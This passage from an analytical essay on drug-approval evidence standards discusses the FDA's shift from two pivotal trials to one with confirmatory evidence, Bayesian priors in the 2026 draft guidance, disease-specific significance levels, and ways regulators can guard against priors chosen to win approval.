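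These estimates concern evidence of effectiveness for one high-risk device. Both regions required proof of safety, so comparing them can't show how much safety testing is best. The right amount of testing also varies by product. Grennan and Town find that trials should be shorter when they cost more, and longer when existing products are already good. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers considers the value of intensive review less clear for lower-risk or mature devices.

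### Choosing between design rules and outcome rules

Outcome rules work well when a poor test reduces the applicant's chance of approval, as when a trial must show a benefit or rule out a stated harm. The applicant then has a reason to find the cheapest adequate design, and usually knows more than the regulator about how to find it. If the regulator required a fixed sample size, the applicant would lose the savings from flexible stopping.

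Design rules work better than a cutoff on the result when a poor test helps the applicant, or when the test's weakness doesn't show in the final number. A narrow confidence interval from healthy 40-year-olds is weak evidence about heart risk in sick 75-year-olds. A drug can also look good because the company compared it with too low a dose of its rival. No cutoff will correct such choices, so the regulator has to specify the patients and the comparison treatment, or in the extreme case the whole procedure.

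To write a good design rule, the regulator must know which harms to look for, because the rule won't catch a harm that nobody thought to measure. The regulator must also know how large an increase matters and how often the harm occurs without the product. This background rate is easy to get wrong. To collect 611 events, a company needs about 15,000 patient-years if 4% of patients have an event each year, but about 61,000 if only 1% do. A rule that sets the number of events adjusts to the true rate automatically, while one that sets the number of patients can turn out far too weak or needlessly expensive.

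The rule must also cover the whole research programme. *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments* (2023) shows that an applicant restricted to certain kinds of experiment can sometimes do better by running several in sequence, choosing each based on earlier results. If a company could run four separate safety trials and count only the best, a drug exactly at the limit would have nearly a 10% chance of passing instead of 2.5%. The FDA guarded against this in 2008 by asking companies to combine their mid-stage and final-stage trials in a single analysis, under a protocol that set out the statistical methods.

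## How many trials: the FDA's substantial-evidence rule

A trial can succeed through luck or through poor design or execution, and one remedy is to ask for another trial. For most of the time since 1962, the FDA has generally wanted two pivotal trials, each convincing on its own. In February 2026, its leaders announced that one trial, backed by other evidence, would normally be enough.

### What the 1962 law required

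According to FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998), Congress began requiring companies to show that drugs were effective as well as safe because it was worried about misleading claims and high prices. Companies had to provide "substantial evidence", which the law defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug would have the effect claimed on its label.

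A federal regulation, FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), lists what such an investigation needs:

- a protocol that states the objectives and the planned analysis
- a valid comparison, for example with a placebo, another dose, an effective existing treatment or, in special cases, past patients
- a selection method which ensures that patients have the disease
- a way of assigning patients to treatments that limits bias, ordinarily at random
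- precautions against bias by patients, observers and analysts, such as hiding who received which treatment
- well-defined and reliable measures of how patients respond
- an adequate analysis of the results, including the effect of any early looks at the data

These are all design rules, and they set no minimum size, power or significance level. The regulation comes closest to requiring power when a company wants to show that its drug is about as good as an existing one. The company must then assess whether its trial could have detected a difference, since two drugs can also look alike if neither worked. The FDA can waive any item on the list for a particular trial.

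The law required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but did not specify how many. The FDA took the plural to mean at least two, and cited a Senate report suggesting that the phrase covered the quantity of evidence as well as its quality. The plural is weak support for that reading, because a law about drugs in general would naturally use it even if each drug needed only one investigation. The agency's scientific reasons for wanting a second trial are much stronger.

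### The arithmetic of a second trial

Requiring a second trial cuts a worthless drug's chance of approval from 2.5% to 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625%. But a good drug also has to pass twice, so if each trial has 90% power, the drug's chance of passing falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

A single larger trial can match both figures with fewer patients. For a given effect, the number of patients a trial needs is proportional to

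(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²,

where *z*₁ is the number of standard errors by which the result must exceed zero to pass, and *z*₂ is the extra margin that gives the desired power. For a 2.5% level and 90% power, these are 1.96 and 1.28. For a 0.0625% level and 81% power, they are 3.23 and 0.88. The single trial therefore needs (3.23 + 0.88)² / [2 × (1.96 + 1.28)²] = 0.80 times as many patients as the two smaller ones together, a saving of about 20%.

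The table assumes that a trial with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power needs 500 patients, and that 300 of every 1,000 drugs tested are good.

| Requirement | Patients per drug | Chance that a good drug passes | Good drugs approved | Bad drugs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2.5% | 500 | 90% | 270 | 17.5 |
| Two trials at 2.5% each | 1,000 | 81% | 243 | 0.4 |
| One trial at 0.0625% | 802 | 81% | 243 | 0.4 |
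| One trial at 0.0625%, larger | 967 | 90% | 270 | 0.4 |

In December 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, defended the coming change. STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs* quotes him as saying that one properly designed trial can achieve the same statistical power as two. That is correct, but one trial protects against chance results as well as two do only if it has to meet the stricter significance level. If the FDA drops one of the two trials and leaves the level at 2.5%, a worthless drug is 40 times as likely to pass.

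Whether a second trial is worth requiring depends on what share of the drugs are good and how much the regulator loses by approving a bad one. In the table, the second trial keeps out 17 bad drugs and 27 good ones. If the regulator gains 1 from each good drug it approves and loses 1 from each bad one, one trial is slightly better, at 0.25 per application against 0.24. If it loses 3 from each bad drug, two trials are better, at 0.24 against 0.22. If only 10 drugs in 1,000 are good, the regulator approves 9 good drugs and about 25 bad ones with one trial, and 8 good drugs and fewer than one bad one with two.

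### Errors that a larger trial does not fix

Chance is only one of the four dangers the FDA listed in 1998. A trial can also have an undetected systematic bias. Its result can depend on something peculiar to one hospital or investigator, such as the patients' diet or other treatments. Occasionally somebody commits fraud. Enrolling more patients makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't correct a bias.

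The next table shows how often a worthless drug would win approval if one trial in 20 had a hidden flaw that made any drug look effective.

| Requirement | If no trials have the flaw | If one design in 20 has it |
|---|---|---|
| One trial at 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| One large trial at 0.0625% | 0.0625% | 5.1% |
| Two trials at 2.5%, same design and same flaw | 0.0625% | 5.1% |
| Two trials at 2.5%, with independent flaws | 0.0625% | 0.5% |

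The large trial and the two different trials protect equally well against chance findings, but if trials can also be flawed, the large trial lets through nine times as many worthless drugs. Repeating a flawed design is no better than running one large trial, so the FDA has preferred two trials that differ, such as one in diabetes patients treated only with diet and exercise and another in patients already taking two or three drugs.

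A large trial at many hospitals does reduce some of these risks. In its 2019 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, FDA wanted no single site to account for most of the effect and looked for consistent results on separate outcomes, such as heart attacks and strokes. But it warned that two consistent findings within a trial do not protect against biased conduct, biased analysis or fraud.

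A second trial protects better against accidents than against an applicant's deliberate choices. A company that succeeds in its first trial by comparing its drug with an outdated treatment can do the same in the second. To prevent this, the regulator has to control the trials' design.

### How one trial became common

The FDA approved some drugs on one trial even before Congress mentioned the possibility. It generally did so only when an excellent trial at many hospitals had shown an important benefit, such as longer survival, and repeating the trial would have been hard to justify ethically. It also accepted one trial of a new use when good trials of the same drug in related diseases or at other doses supported the result.

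In 1997 Congress wrote this flexibility into the law. The FDA may now accept "one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation and confirmatory evidence" if it determines that these are sufficient. The 1998 guidance explained when it might do so, but the agency continued to interpret the law as generally requiring two trials. It repeated this interpretation in 2019 and added that a large multicentre trial with very persuasive results could count, scientifically and legally, as several trials.

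Four years later, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness With One Adequate and Well-Controlled Clinical Investigation* (2023) set out seven types of confirmatory evidence:

- trials of the drug in a related disease
- evidence of how the drug works in the body
- results from a relevant animal model
- evidence from other drugs of the same class
- records of how the disease develops without treatment
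- data from ordinary medical practice
- results from patients who received the drug before approval, outside a trial

A company would need less confirmation for a more persuasive trial. It also had to submit all relevant data, so it could not pick only the favorable sources.

By then, approval based on one trial was no longer unusual. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* cites a report that almost half of the new drugs approved in 2018 relied on a single trial. STAT cites a *JAMA* analysis that puts the share at more than half for 2020. It is hard to judge the strength of the evidence from these counts, because a trial of 10,000 heart patients and a trial of 100 cancer patients each count as one. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, says that many of the heart trials he worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

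### The February announcement and the June draft

Makary and Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced the new default in a medical journal article, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They wrote that the FDA would now base approval of new products on one adequate and well-controlled trial with confirmatory evidence. The agency might still require more trials if a drug's mechanism was vague, if the outcome was short-term, unstable or a surrogate, or if the trial had some other weakness.

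A formal proposal followed in June. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a revision of the FDA's 2019 draft, describes two ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary good trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs in the same class. Or it can support one "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase data.

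| Question | 2019 draft | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is the usual route? | Two trials in many situations | One trial with confirmatory evidence, although companies may run more |
| Can one large trial stand alone? | Yes, if it is persuasive enough to count as several | No, it always needs confirmatory evidence |
| When might the FDA want a second trial? | Generally, unless an exception applies | When the first has a specific weakness, such as unrepresentative patients or too little safety data |
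| What significance level must a single trial meet? | No fixed level, but a large trial standing alone must be statistically "very persuasive" | Possibly stricter than 2.5% if the prior is low |

In its notice announcing the draft, FDA says it dropped the idea of one trial counting as several because this may have caused confusion. The change makes the standard stricter on paper, but a company would already have the early-phase data that can support a highly persuasive trial, because it uses the same data to justify starting the trial.

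For grave or rare diseases and those without good treatments, the FDA may also accept a significance level looser than 2.5%, or weaker forms of confirmation. For instance, evidence of how the drug works might be enough confirmation if a single faulty gene causes the disease and the drug corrects the fault. Records of untreated patients might support a trial that shows a marked improvement in survival. AgencyIQ's *In marked shift, the FDA is increasingly tolerant of single pivotal trials* reports that the 2019 draft already suggested the agency might accept somewhat weaker statistical results.

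Specialists disagree about how much this changes. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, concludes in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, where companies used to have to justify leaving it out. John Rex, a physician who develops anti-infective drugs, writes in AMR.Solutions' *FDA Substantial Effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) that the draft contains nothing dramatically new and clarifies a principle that dates from the 1990s. Both can be right, because negotiations now start from a different position under the same legal standard.

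The FDA took comments until 22 September 2026. In late August, the FDA's web page still described the document as a draft that was not for implementation. The agency plans to withdraw the 1998 guidance once it finalizes the new document.

### What confirmatory evidence is worth

A drug that works is 36 times as likely as one that doesn't to pass a trial with 90% power and a 2.5% significance level (0.9/0.025), so a pass multiplies the odds that the drug works by 36. If the probability that it works is 0.01 before any trial, one pass raises it to 0.27, and a pass in a second, independent trial raises it to 0.93. If the second trial were replaced by confirmatory evidence that is three times as likely when the drug works as when it doesn't, the probability would rise from 0.27 to 0.52.

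For a drug with a prior of 0.3, passing one trial already raises the probability that it works to 0.94, and the same modest confirmation raises it to 0.98. So confirmatory evidence can replace a second trial if the drug was promising to begin with. If the drug was unlikely to work, that evidence would have to be about as strong as another trial. The FDA follows the same logic in its draft when it warns that a 2.5% level may not be strict enough for a single trial when the drug's mechanism or the disease is poorly understood.

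This calculation goes wrong if the regulator counts the same evidence twice. Early-phase results may be the reason for giving a drug a prior of 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the regulator has already used those results to justify a 2.5% level, it shouldn't multiply the odds again when the company submits them as confirmation.

Confirmatory evidence taken from the pivotal trial itself has a similar weakness. The FDA approved Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, on one mid-stage trial and accepted survival data from that same trial as confirmatory evidence, according to Citeline's *What ‘Confirmatory Evidence’ Does US FDA Need*. Any flaw in how the investigators chose or followed patients could have affected both results. A larger trial later found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2024.

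### The case for one trial and the objections

Prasad and Makary argue mainly that biology has advanced. Two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked. Companies now know much more about a drug's target and can check whether the drug hits it, so a drug that reaches the final stage should have a higher prior probability of working. Their best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts, and whose effect later showed up in national death rates.

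But almost any rule would have approved imatinib. A second trial matters most for a drug with a modest effect, because a slight bias could produce a similar result. The prior probability that a drug works also depends on the rule, because requiring one trial at 2.5% deters companies from testing drugs they know are worthless less than requiring two does. Prasad and Makary expect a "surge in drug development" from the new default. If that happens, some of the additional drugs may be ones that companies had judged too weak to pass two trials.

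Requiring one pivotal trial instead of two saves companies money and time. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30–150 million, and Gibson Dunn estimates that a second one typically costs $50–500 million and takes two to four years. Prasad and Makary also hope that cheaper research will weaken the industry's case for high prices. An industry expert who spoke anonymously to Al-Faruque (2026) for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* doubted that prices would fall. A company with a patent can charge what buyers will pay, whatever its trials cost.

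Prasad and Makary answer critics who fear lower standards by arguing that the FDA also approved ineffective and unsafe drugs under the two-trial rule. Even four trials can mislead if the comparison treatment is poor or the company chose its analysis after seeing the data. They would rather have reviewers spend their limited time making sure that one trial is good. This is a strong argument against counting trials mechanically, but it doesn't show that one good trial is as safe a basis for approval as two good ones, because even a careful reviewer will miss some flaws.

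Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, told STAT that the FDA was disempowering itself. Two officials in its drug centre said that reviewers and their chief, Richard Pazdur, thought the change would make it harder to ask for more evidence. Pazdur left the agency and later cited the policy and the way it became public as one of his reasons. Makary denied that the FDA was lowering any standard, and both the article and the draft allow reviewers to ask for a second trial. It is hard to predict how often they will do so against a company's wishes. Prasad and Makary themselves stress that defaults influence institutions, which is a reason to take Kesselheim's worry seriously.

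One of the officials also called the plan legally unsound. The 1997 amendment lets the FDA rely on one trial when it determines, "based on relevant science", that the evidence is sufficient. That wording seems to require a judgement about each particular drug, so a rule that one trial is always enough would be hard to defend. A default with exceptions is legally safer, and Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought the law might allow it.

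Other critics objected to how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece could not replace a detailed explanation, and asked what data it was based on and whom the authors had consulted. Robert Steinbrook, of the consumer group Public Citizen, asked in *Outrage of the Month* (2026) whether the default was official policy or just the view of two officials who might soon leave. Prasad's departure became public in March, and by June Arnold & Porter was calling Makary the "then" commissioner. The June draft partly answers Steinbrook's question, since the agency kept the policy and asked for public comment. But neither the draft nor the notice includes a study of how drugs approved on one trial have turned out, which would be the best evidence on whether the change is wise.

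Companies have a different complaint: they still can't tell what evidence will be enough. The trade association BIO (2023) asked the FDA to publish real cases in which one trial with confirmatory evidence had succeeded, and anonymized cases in which it had failed. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest asking for examples of a "highly persuasive" trial in particular fields of medicine. Without such examples, the FDA has not really committed itself to a standard, and companies will design trials around their guess of what it will accept.

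### How applicants may redesign their trials

Under the two-trial rule, a company that wanted a 90% chance of approval for a drug that worked had to give each trial about 95% power. In the example above, that takes about 1,230 patients in total. If one trial at the 2.5% level is enough, it takes 500. The company could run a larger trial, and with 1,000 patients its power would be 99.6%, but a worthless drug would still pass 2.5% of the time. To protect against chance results as well as two trials did, the FDA has to announce a stricter level before the company chooses its design.

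A single trial also has to be more comprehensive. The FDA expects a highly persuasive trial to enrol a broad group of patients at several sites, include enough Americans and compare the drug with current treatment. A company might otherwise prefer a narrow group in which the drug is most likely to look good. Two trials could cover different patients, so a trial that is too narrow leaves a larger gap in the evidence when it is the only one.

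The FDA's treatment of failed trials gives a company that expects to need several attempts a reason to start with a small trial, because a failure will do less damage to its case. The agency says that it will consider every relevant trial, and that a failure could cast doubt on a success if it rules out a meaningful benefit. A small failed trial rarely rules one out, and in 1998 the agency gave inadequate power as one possible reason for discounting a failure. The demand for high power in a single persuasive trial limits the tactic of starting small only if the FDA applies that demand to the whole series of trials and corrects for the number of attempts.

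Gibson Dunn recommends that many companies combine the middle and final stages of testing in one continuous trial, which first finds the right dose and then tests whether the drug works. It suggests this trial could supply both the pivotal and the confirmatory evidence. This would save time, but the two stages would probably share hospitals, investigators and measurements, and therefore many of the same flaws. When a company uses records of untreated patients as confirmatory evidence, the FDA already asks that they be separate from any records used as the trial's comparison group. The FDA could extend that rule and require at least some confirmatory evidence to come from outside the pivotal trial.

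## Using prior information in the approval standard

A regulator that accepts confirmatory evidence in place of a second trial must judge how much weight to give that evidence. Under a Bayesian approval rule, the regulator calculates this weight by formula and approves the drug if the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds a set level.

The prior here is a bell curve over possible effect sizes, whereas in most of the earlier examples it was a single number. The curve's mean is the best guess before the trial, and its standard deviation measures how uncertain that guess is.

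In drug trials, the prior is one more part of the test that the applicant designs. The company proposes it in the trial protocol, and the FDA decides whether to accept it.

### One trial and three priors

Suppose a trial estimates a drug's effect at 0.20, where zero means no effect, with a standard error of 0.12. The regulator requires a 97.5% probability that the effect is above zero. On the trial's evidence alone, the probability is about 95%, so the drug fails.

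Now suppose the company proposes a prior with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.15. To combine it with the trial, the regulator weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error or standard deviation. The trial's precision is 1/0.12² = 69.4 and the prior's is 1/0.15² = 44.4, so the posterior mean is

(69.4 × 0.20 + 44.4 × 0.25) / (69.4 + 44.4) = 0.22.

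The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(69.4 + 44.4) = 0.094. The mean is now 2.34 standard deviations above zero, so the probability of a benefit is 99% and the drug passes. With a sceptical prior that has the same spread but a mean of zero, the probability is 90% and the drug fails.

| Prior | Probability of benefit | Lowest estimate that would pass | Chance that a drug with no effect passes | Chance that a drug with an effect of 0.25 passes |
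|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trial alone) | 95% | 0.24 | 2.5% | 55% |
| Favorable, mean 0.25 | 99% | 0.14 | 12% | 82% |
| Sceptical, mean 0 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.6% | 33% |

The favorable prior has the same effect as loosening the significance level from 2.5% to 12%, so a company that can choose its prior freely can choose its own significance level. It would need almost 90% more patients to have an 82% chance of passing at the 2.5% level. With a slightly stronger prior, it would not need a trial, because a prior with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.12 already implies a 98% probability of benefit.

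Whether the 12% should worry the regulator depends on the prior's accuracy. If the effects of drugs like this one do center on 0.25 with that spread, useless drugs are rare, and only about 0.4% of the drugs that pass have no benefit. If the effects center on zero, about 7% do.

A company can end up with too favorable a prior without being dishonest. Suppose it runs small early trials of 20 useless compounds, each with a standard error of 0.15. On average, one of them will show an effect of 0.25 or more by chance. The company takes that compound forward and uses the early result as its prior. Gelman (2026), in *Why and how to do Bayes for clinical trials*, gives centering a prior on a noisy past estimate as an example of a badly constructed prior.

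### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on when companies may use Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug trial. The FDA said in its press release that these methods could reduce the cost and length of trials, and might be especially valuable for children's diseases and rare diseases, which have few patients to enrol. The guidance was still a draft in June, when Clinical Leader covered it in a newsletter, *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

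FDA writes the usual success criterion as

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*,

where *d* is the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and *c* is the required probability. In the example, *a* is zero and *c* is 97.5%. The company must justify both numbers, and the FDA describes three ways to choose them.

The first is calibration, in which the company sets *a* at zero and chooses *c* so that a drug with no effect has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. The FDA considers this suitable when the prior contains no outside information, or when the company uses Bayesian methods only to adapt the trial as results come in. Calibration makes little sense for a trial meant to borrow information. With the favorable prior in the example, *c* would have to rise to 99.5%, and the lowest passing estimate would return to 0.24, the same as without a prior.

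The second is to take the posterior probability at face value. If *c* is 98%, the regulator accepts a 2% chance that the drug doesn't work. This is reasonable only if the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, including the unfavorable evidence.

The third approach is to weigh benefits against risks. If the drug had side effects that only an effect above 0.05 could outweigh, the regulator would set *a* at 0.05. Even with the favorable prior, the probability that the effect exceeds *a* would be 96.5%, and the drug would fail. The FDA also allows companies to propose a criterion that minimizes the expected harm from wrong decisions.

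If the company and the FDA agree not to calibrate, the company has to show in other ways that the trial is reliable, usually by simulating it thousands of times. In each simulation, it draws a true effect from a "design prior", generates data from that effect, and analyses the data with the "analysis prior" it will use in the real trial. It can then report Bayesian power (the chance of success averaged over the design prior) and the share of successful simulated trials in which the drug really worked.

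The FDA wants companies to try several design priors, including pessimistic ones. In the example, Bayesian power is 71% if the favorable prior serves as both the analysis prior and the design prior. It falls to 23% if the company keeps the favorable analysis prior but draws the true effects from the sceptical prior.

The company should send the FDA its plan before the trial starts. The plan should fix:

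- the prior, with the evidence and assumptions behind it
- the statistical model for the trial's data
- the success criteria, including those for any early looks at the results
- the simulations, with their code
- further analyses with other reasonable priors

According to Ji (2026) in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the central message for companies is that they must justify these choices, "not merely that 'Bayes is allowed'".

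### Borrowing from earlier trials

Companies have already used earlier trials in this way. Rebyota, which the FDA approved in 2022, prevents a gut infection from coming back. The main analysis of its final-stage trial formally included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial of Rebyota. For two diabetes drugs, empagliflozin and linagliptin, supporting analyses of trials in children borrowed data from trials in adults. FDA reviewers accepted this because the disease works similarly in both groups, although it progresses differently.

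Before borrowing, the company has to establish how relevant the earlier evidence is, because the patients, outcome measures or standard treatment may have differed. The FDA prefers companies to borrow from randomized comparisons, since a comparison with past patients requires more assumptions. It also normally wants data on individual patients.

Even relevant prior evidence usually needs discounting, meaning it gets less weight than new data. FDA points out that undiscounted adult results would often meet the success criterion by themselves, so the results of a trial in children could not change the decision.

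The simplest method is to discount the prior by a fixed factor. The favorable prior in the example carries 64% as much information as the trial. If the trial had 500 patients, the prior would count for as much as 320 more, which is its effective sample size. A discount factor of 0.5 reduces this to 160. The probability of benefit is then 97.9%, and the drug still passes. With a factor of 0.25, the probability is 96.8%, and the drug fails. The verdict changes at a factor of about 0.4, and it would be hard to prove that 0.5 is right and 0.25 is wrong.

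Other methods let the trial's results determine the discount. The company could use a mixture prior that gives equal weight to the favorable prior and to a very vague one with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the trial's estimate is 0.20, which agrees with the favorable prior, that prior's weight rises from 50% to 84%. If the estimate is −0.20, the weight falls to 26%. With the mixture prior, a drug with no effect passes about 7% of the time instead of 12%. The company still has to choose the starting weights, so a mixture reduces the problem of a self-serving prior but doesn't remove it.

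The FDA also describes sceptical priors, which it considers natural when several closely related drugs have failed, but notes that they have not been standard practice. Companies have little reason to volunteer a sceptical prior, since it lowers even a good drug's chance of passing.

### How this differs from earlier practice

In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, the FDA favored priors based on data over priors based on opinion and asked companies to consult the agency early. It treated the false-positive rate as an important check on the design, but accepted that good prior information could justify a higher rate.

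Slides from UCSF's *American Course on Drug Development* describe a similar approach, in which the company and the FDA agreed on the prior in advance. If the prior was too informative, they could discount it, make the success criterion stricter or enlarge the trial.

The FDA's 2026 draft guidance goes further and no longer insists on controlling the false-positive rate when the prior is informative. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek (2026) call this a major break from the past. According to Harrell's *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), the agency has never before proposed purely Bayesian measures of a trial's reliability.

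Industry welcomed the draft, but *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the trade groups PhRMA and BIO did not want the FDA to confine Bayesian methods mainly to children's and rare diseases. Both also worried that the paperwork would deter companies. BIO asked the FDA to state more clearly when companies must calibrate. This lack of clarity is probably the most important gap in the draft, because a company that doesn't know whether the FDA will allow a 12% false-positive rate or insist on 2.5% can't tell how many patients it needs.

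In other comments, the American Academy of Pediatrics asked the FDA not to treat children as a single group, because adult data may be a good guide for a 15-year-old but a poor one for a toddler. The drug company EMD Serono suggested that companies running uncalibrated trials should say in advance how often they expect to look at the results.

There is little experience to settle these questions. In *RWE Collaborative Comment Letter on Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials*, Nafie, Shields and colleagues (2026) refer to reports that the FDA has received few Bayesian submissions. They add that China has issued guidance on borrowing outside data and that the European regulator expects to publish a paper on Bayesian methods in 2028.

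### A different significance level for each disease

The FDA's third way of setting the standard requires numerical estimates of the harm from each kind of error. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made these estimates in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They found that the best significance level was between 23.9% and 27.8% for a pancreatic cancer drug, about ten times the usual 2.5%, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for a prostate cancer drug.

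The working-paper version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), shows how the calculation works. In its model, a drug is equally likely to have a benefit of a fixed size or to have no benefit and harmful side effects. Let *N* be the number of people with the disease, *n* the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups, *c*₁ the harm to each person who takes a useless drug, and *c*₂ the harm to each person who goes without an effective one.

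| | Harm from a wrong decision | Harm from the trial itself |
|---|---|---|
| The drug is useless | *Nc*₁ if the regulator approves it | *nc*₁, for the patients who took it |
| The drug works | *Nc*₂ if the regulator rejects it | 0.00004 × *n* × *Nc*₂, for the delay |

The delay from a trial with 1,000 patients per group therefore does 4% as much harm as rejecting an effective drug. The regulator chooses the trial's size and pass mark together to minimize average total harm.

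Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated *c*₂ by using national data on deaths and disability to give each disease a severity between 0 and 1. They set *c*₁ for every drug to 0.07, the average severity of harm from medical treatment.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
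| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The best level was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases. Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the usual standard, a 2.5% level with 90% power, and found that it suits a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any on their list.

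The trials in the table are large, and nearly all have more than 98% power. So the recommendation for pancreatic cancer is to run a large trial that almost never misses an effective drug, and to accept many more false approvals in return.

The levels depend strongly on the assumptions. If the probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Much of this increase occurs because the best trial also shrinks by about a third. At the original trial size, the level would rise only to about 33%. The same formulas give a level of about 11% if the probability is 30%, as in the baseline example, and about 13% if the probability stays at 50% but side effects are twice as harmful.

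The severity scores are averages, which can hide large differences between patients. Many men live with prostate cancer for years, but a man whose cancer has spread may view risk much as a pancreatic cancer patient does. The calculation also ignores how companies would respond. At a level near 28%, testing weak products would be profitable in far more markets, and the 50% starting probability would no longer hold.

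Because of these weaknesses, the calculation is a poor guide to exact levels, but its ranking of diseases is more convincing. Side effects would have to be many times worse for pancreatic cancer drugs than for prostate cancer drugs to justify using the same level for both diseases.

### Fixed error rates or decisions based on costs

Supporters of a decision-based standard object that the conventional levels are arbitrary. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace them to manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good batch has very different consequences from denying a dying patient an effective drug. UCLA Anderson Review, describing a later model for varying the standard, notes that people who have run out of treatments may want drugs that newly diagnosed patients would consider too risky.

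Gelman and colleagues also argue that regulators already use prior information but don't write it down. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that some approvals after a second review were based on a new interpretation of old evidence. An explicit prior would at least let outsiders see what had changed.

Sceptics fear that the standard would become negotiable. Scott Evans and three other statisticians, whose objections Gelman quotes and answers, warn that Bayesian methods can lose some of the benefits of randomization, introduce company-specific priors and rely on assumptions that nobody can check. Gelman rejects the first objection because a Bayesian analysis still uses the randomized comparison, but accepts that a bad prior can produce a bad answer. Gelman also agrees that Bayesian methods involve more assumptions, but considers them necessary to correct for noise and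 bias.

Gelman adds that the choice of method matters little when a trial is large and clean. This is truer of the estimate than of the error rate. If the trial in the example were nearly six times as large, the favorable prior would move an estimate of 0.20 only to about 0.205, but a drug with no effect would still pass 6.5% of the time.

The two sides partly measure different things. A fixed error rate limits the share of useless drugs that pass, whereas a posterior probability threshold limits the share of passing drugs that are useless. The FDA argues that the error rate is a poor measure of how much prior information a company has borrowed, since it assumes that the drug has no effect while the prior assumes that it probably has one. This reasoning is sound for a regulator that trusts the prior. But a company that knows its drug is useless cares only about its chance of passing, which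 determines whether it can profit from seeking approval anyway. A regulator facing such companies needs to know the error rate even if it bases its decision on the posterior probability.

### Guarding against priors picked to win

A reader of Gelman's article asked why a regulator would let the company choose the prior, and called this a conflict of interest. Gelman replied that companies also choose the statistical model and the effect size used to plan the trial, and that choosing the prior is acceptable if they have to justify it. The reply is fair, but it means the protection depends entirely on how well the regulator checks the justification.

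A company that must fix its prior before the trial can't choose one to fit the results, but it can still choose among earlier results it has already seen. FDA therefore suggests that it can help to settle the borrowing method before anyone knows the results of the trials supplying the data. Where that is impossible, the company should set its criteria for including studies before it searches for them, list the sources it left out and explain why.

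The regulator can also require the prior to reflect the record of similar drugs as well as the company's own early trial. Suppose the effects of such drugs center on zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the company's early trial found 0.25 with a standard error of 0.15. Combining the two gives a prior with a mean of 0.125 instead of 0.25. After the final trial, the probability of benefit is 97.7%, so the drug barely passes, and a drug with no effect would pass about 5% of the time. The company still gets credit for its early result, but much less than if it had used that result alone.

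Gelman and colleagues propose that researchers state the prior clearly and let readers see how much it influences the result. The FDA's extra analyses serve the second purpose. In the example, they would show that the drug passes only with the favorable prior. The draft does not say what the FDA should do in that case. Unless the FDA decides beforehand which other priors the drug must also pass under, it will have to decide after the trial is finished, when the company is asking for approval.

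The strongest safeguard is for the regulator to set the prior itself. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA sees confidential applications from the whole industry, including failures that other companies don't know about, so it could form better-informed priors than anyone else. They would let a board of patients, doctors and companies advise on how harmful each kind of error would be, but leave decisions to the FDA so that no party could manipulate the process. But an applicant would find it hard to check or dispute a prior based on confidential failures. The FDA could publish a default prior for each class of drugs, based on anonymized results, and require evidence from any company that wanted a more favorable one.

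## Agreeing the test protocol in advance

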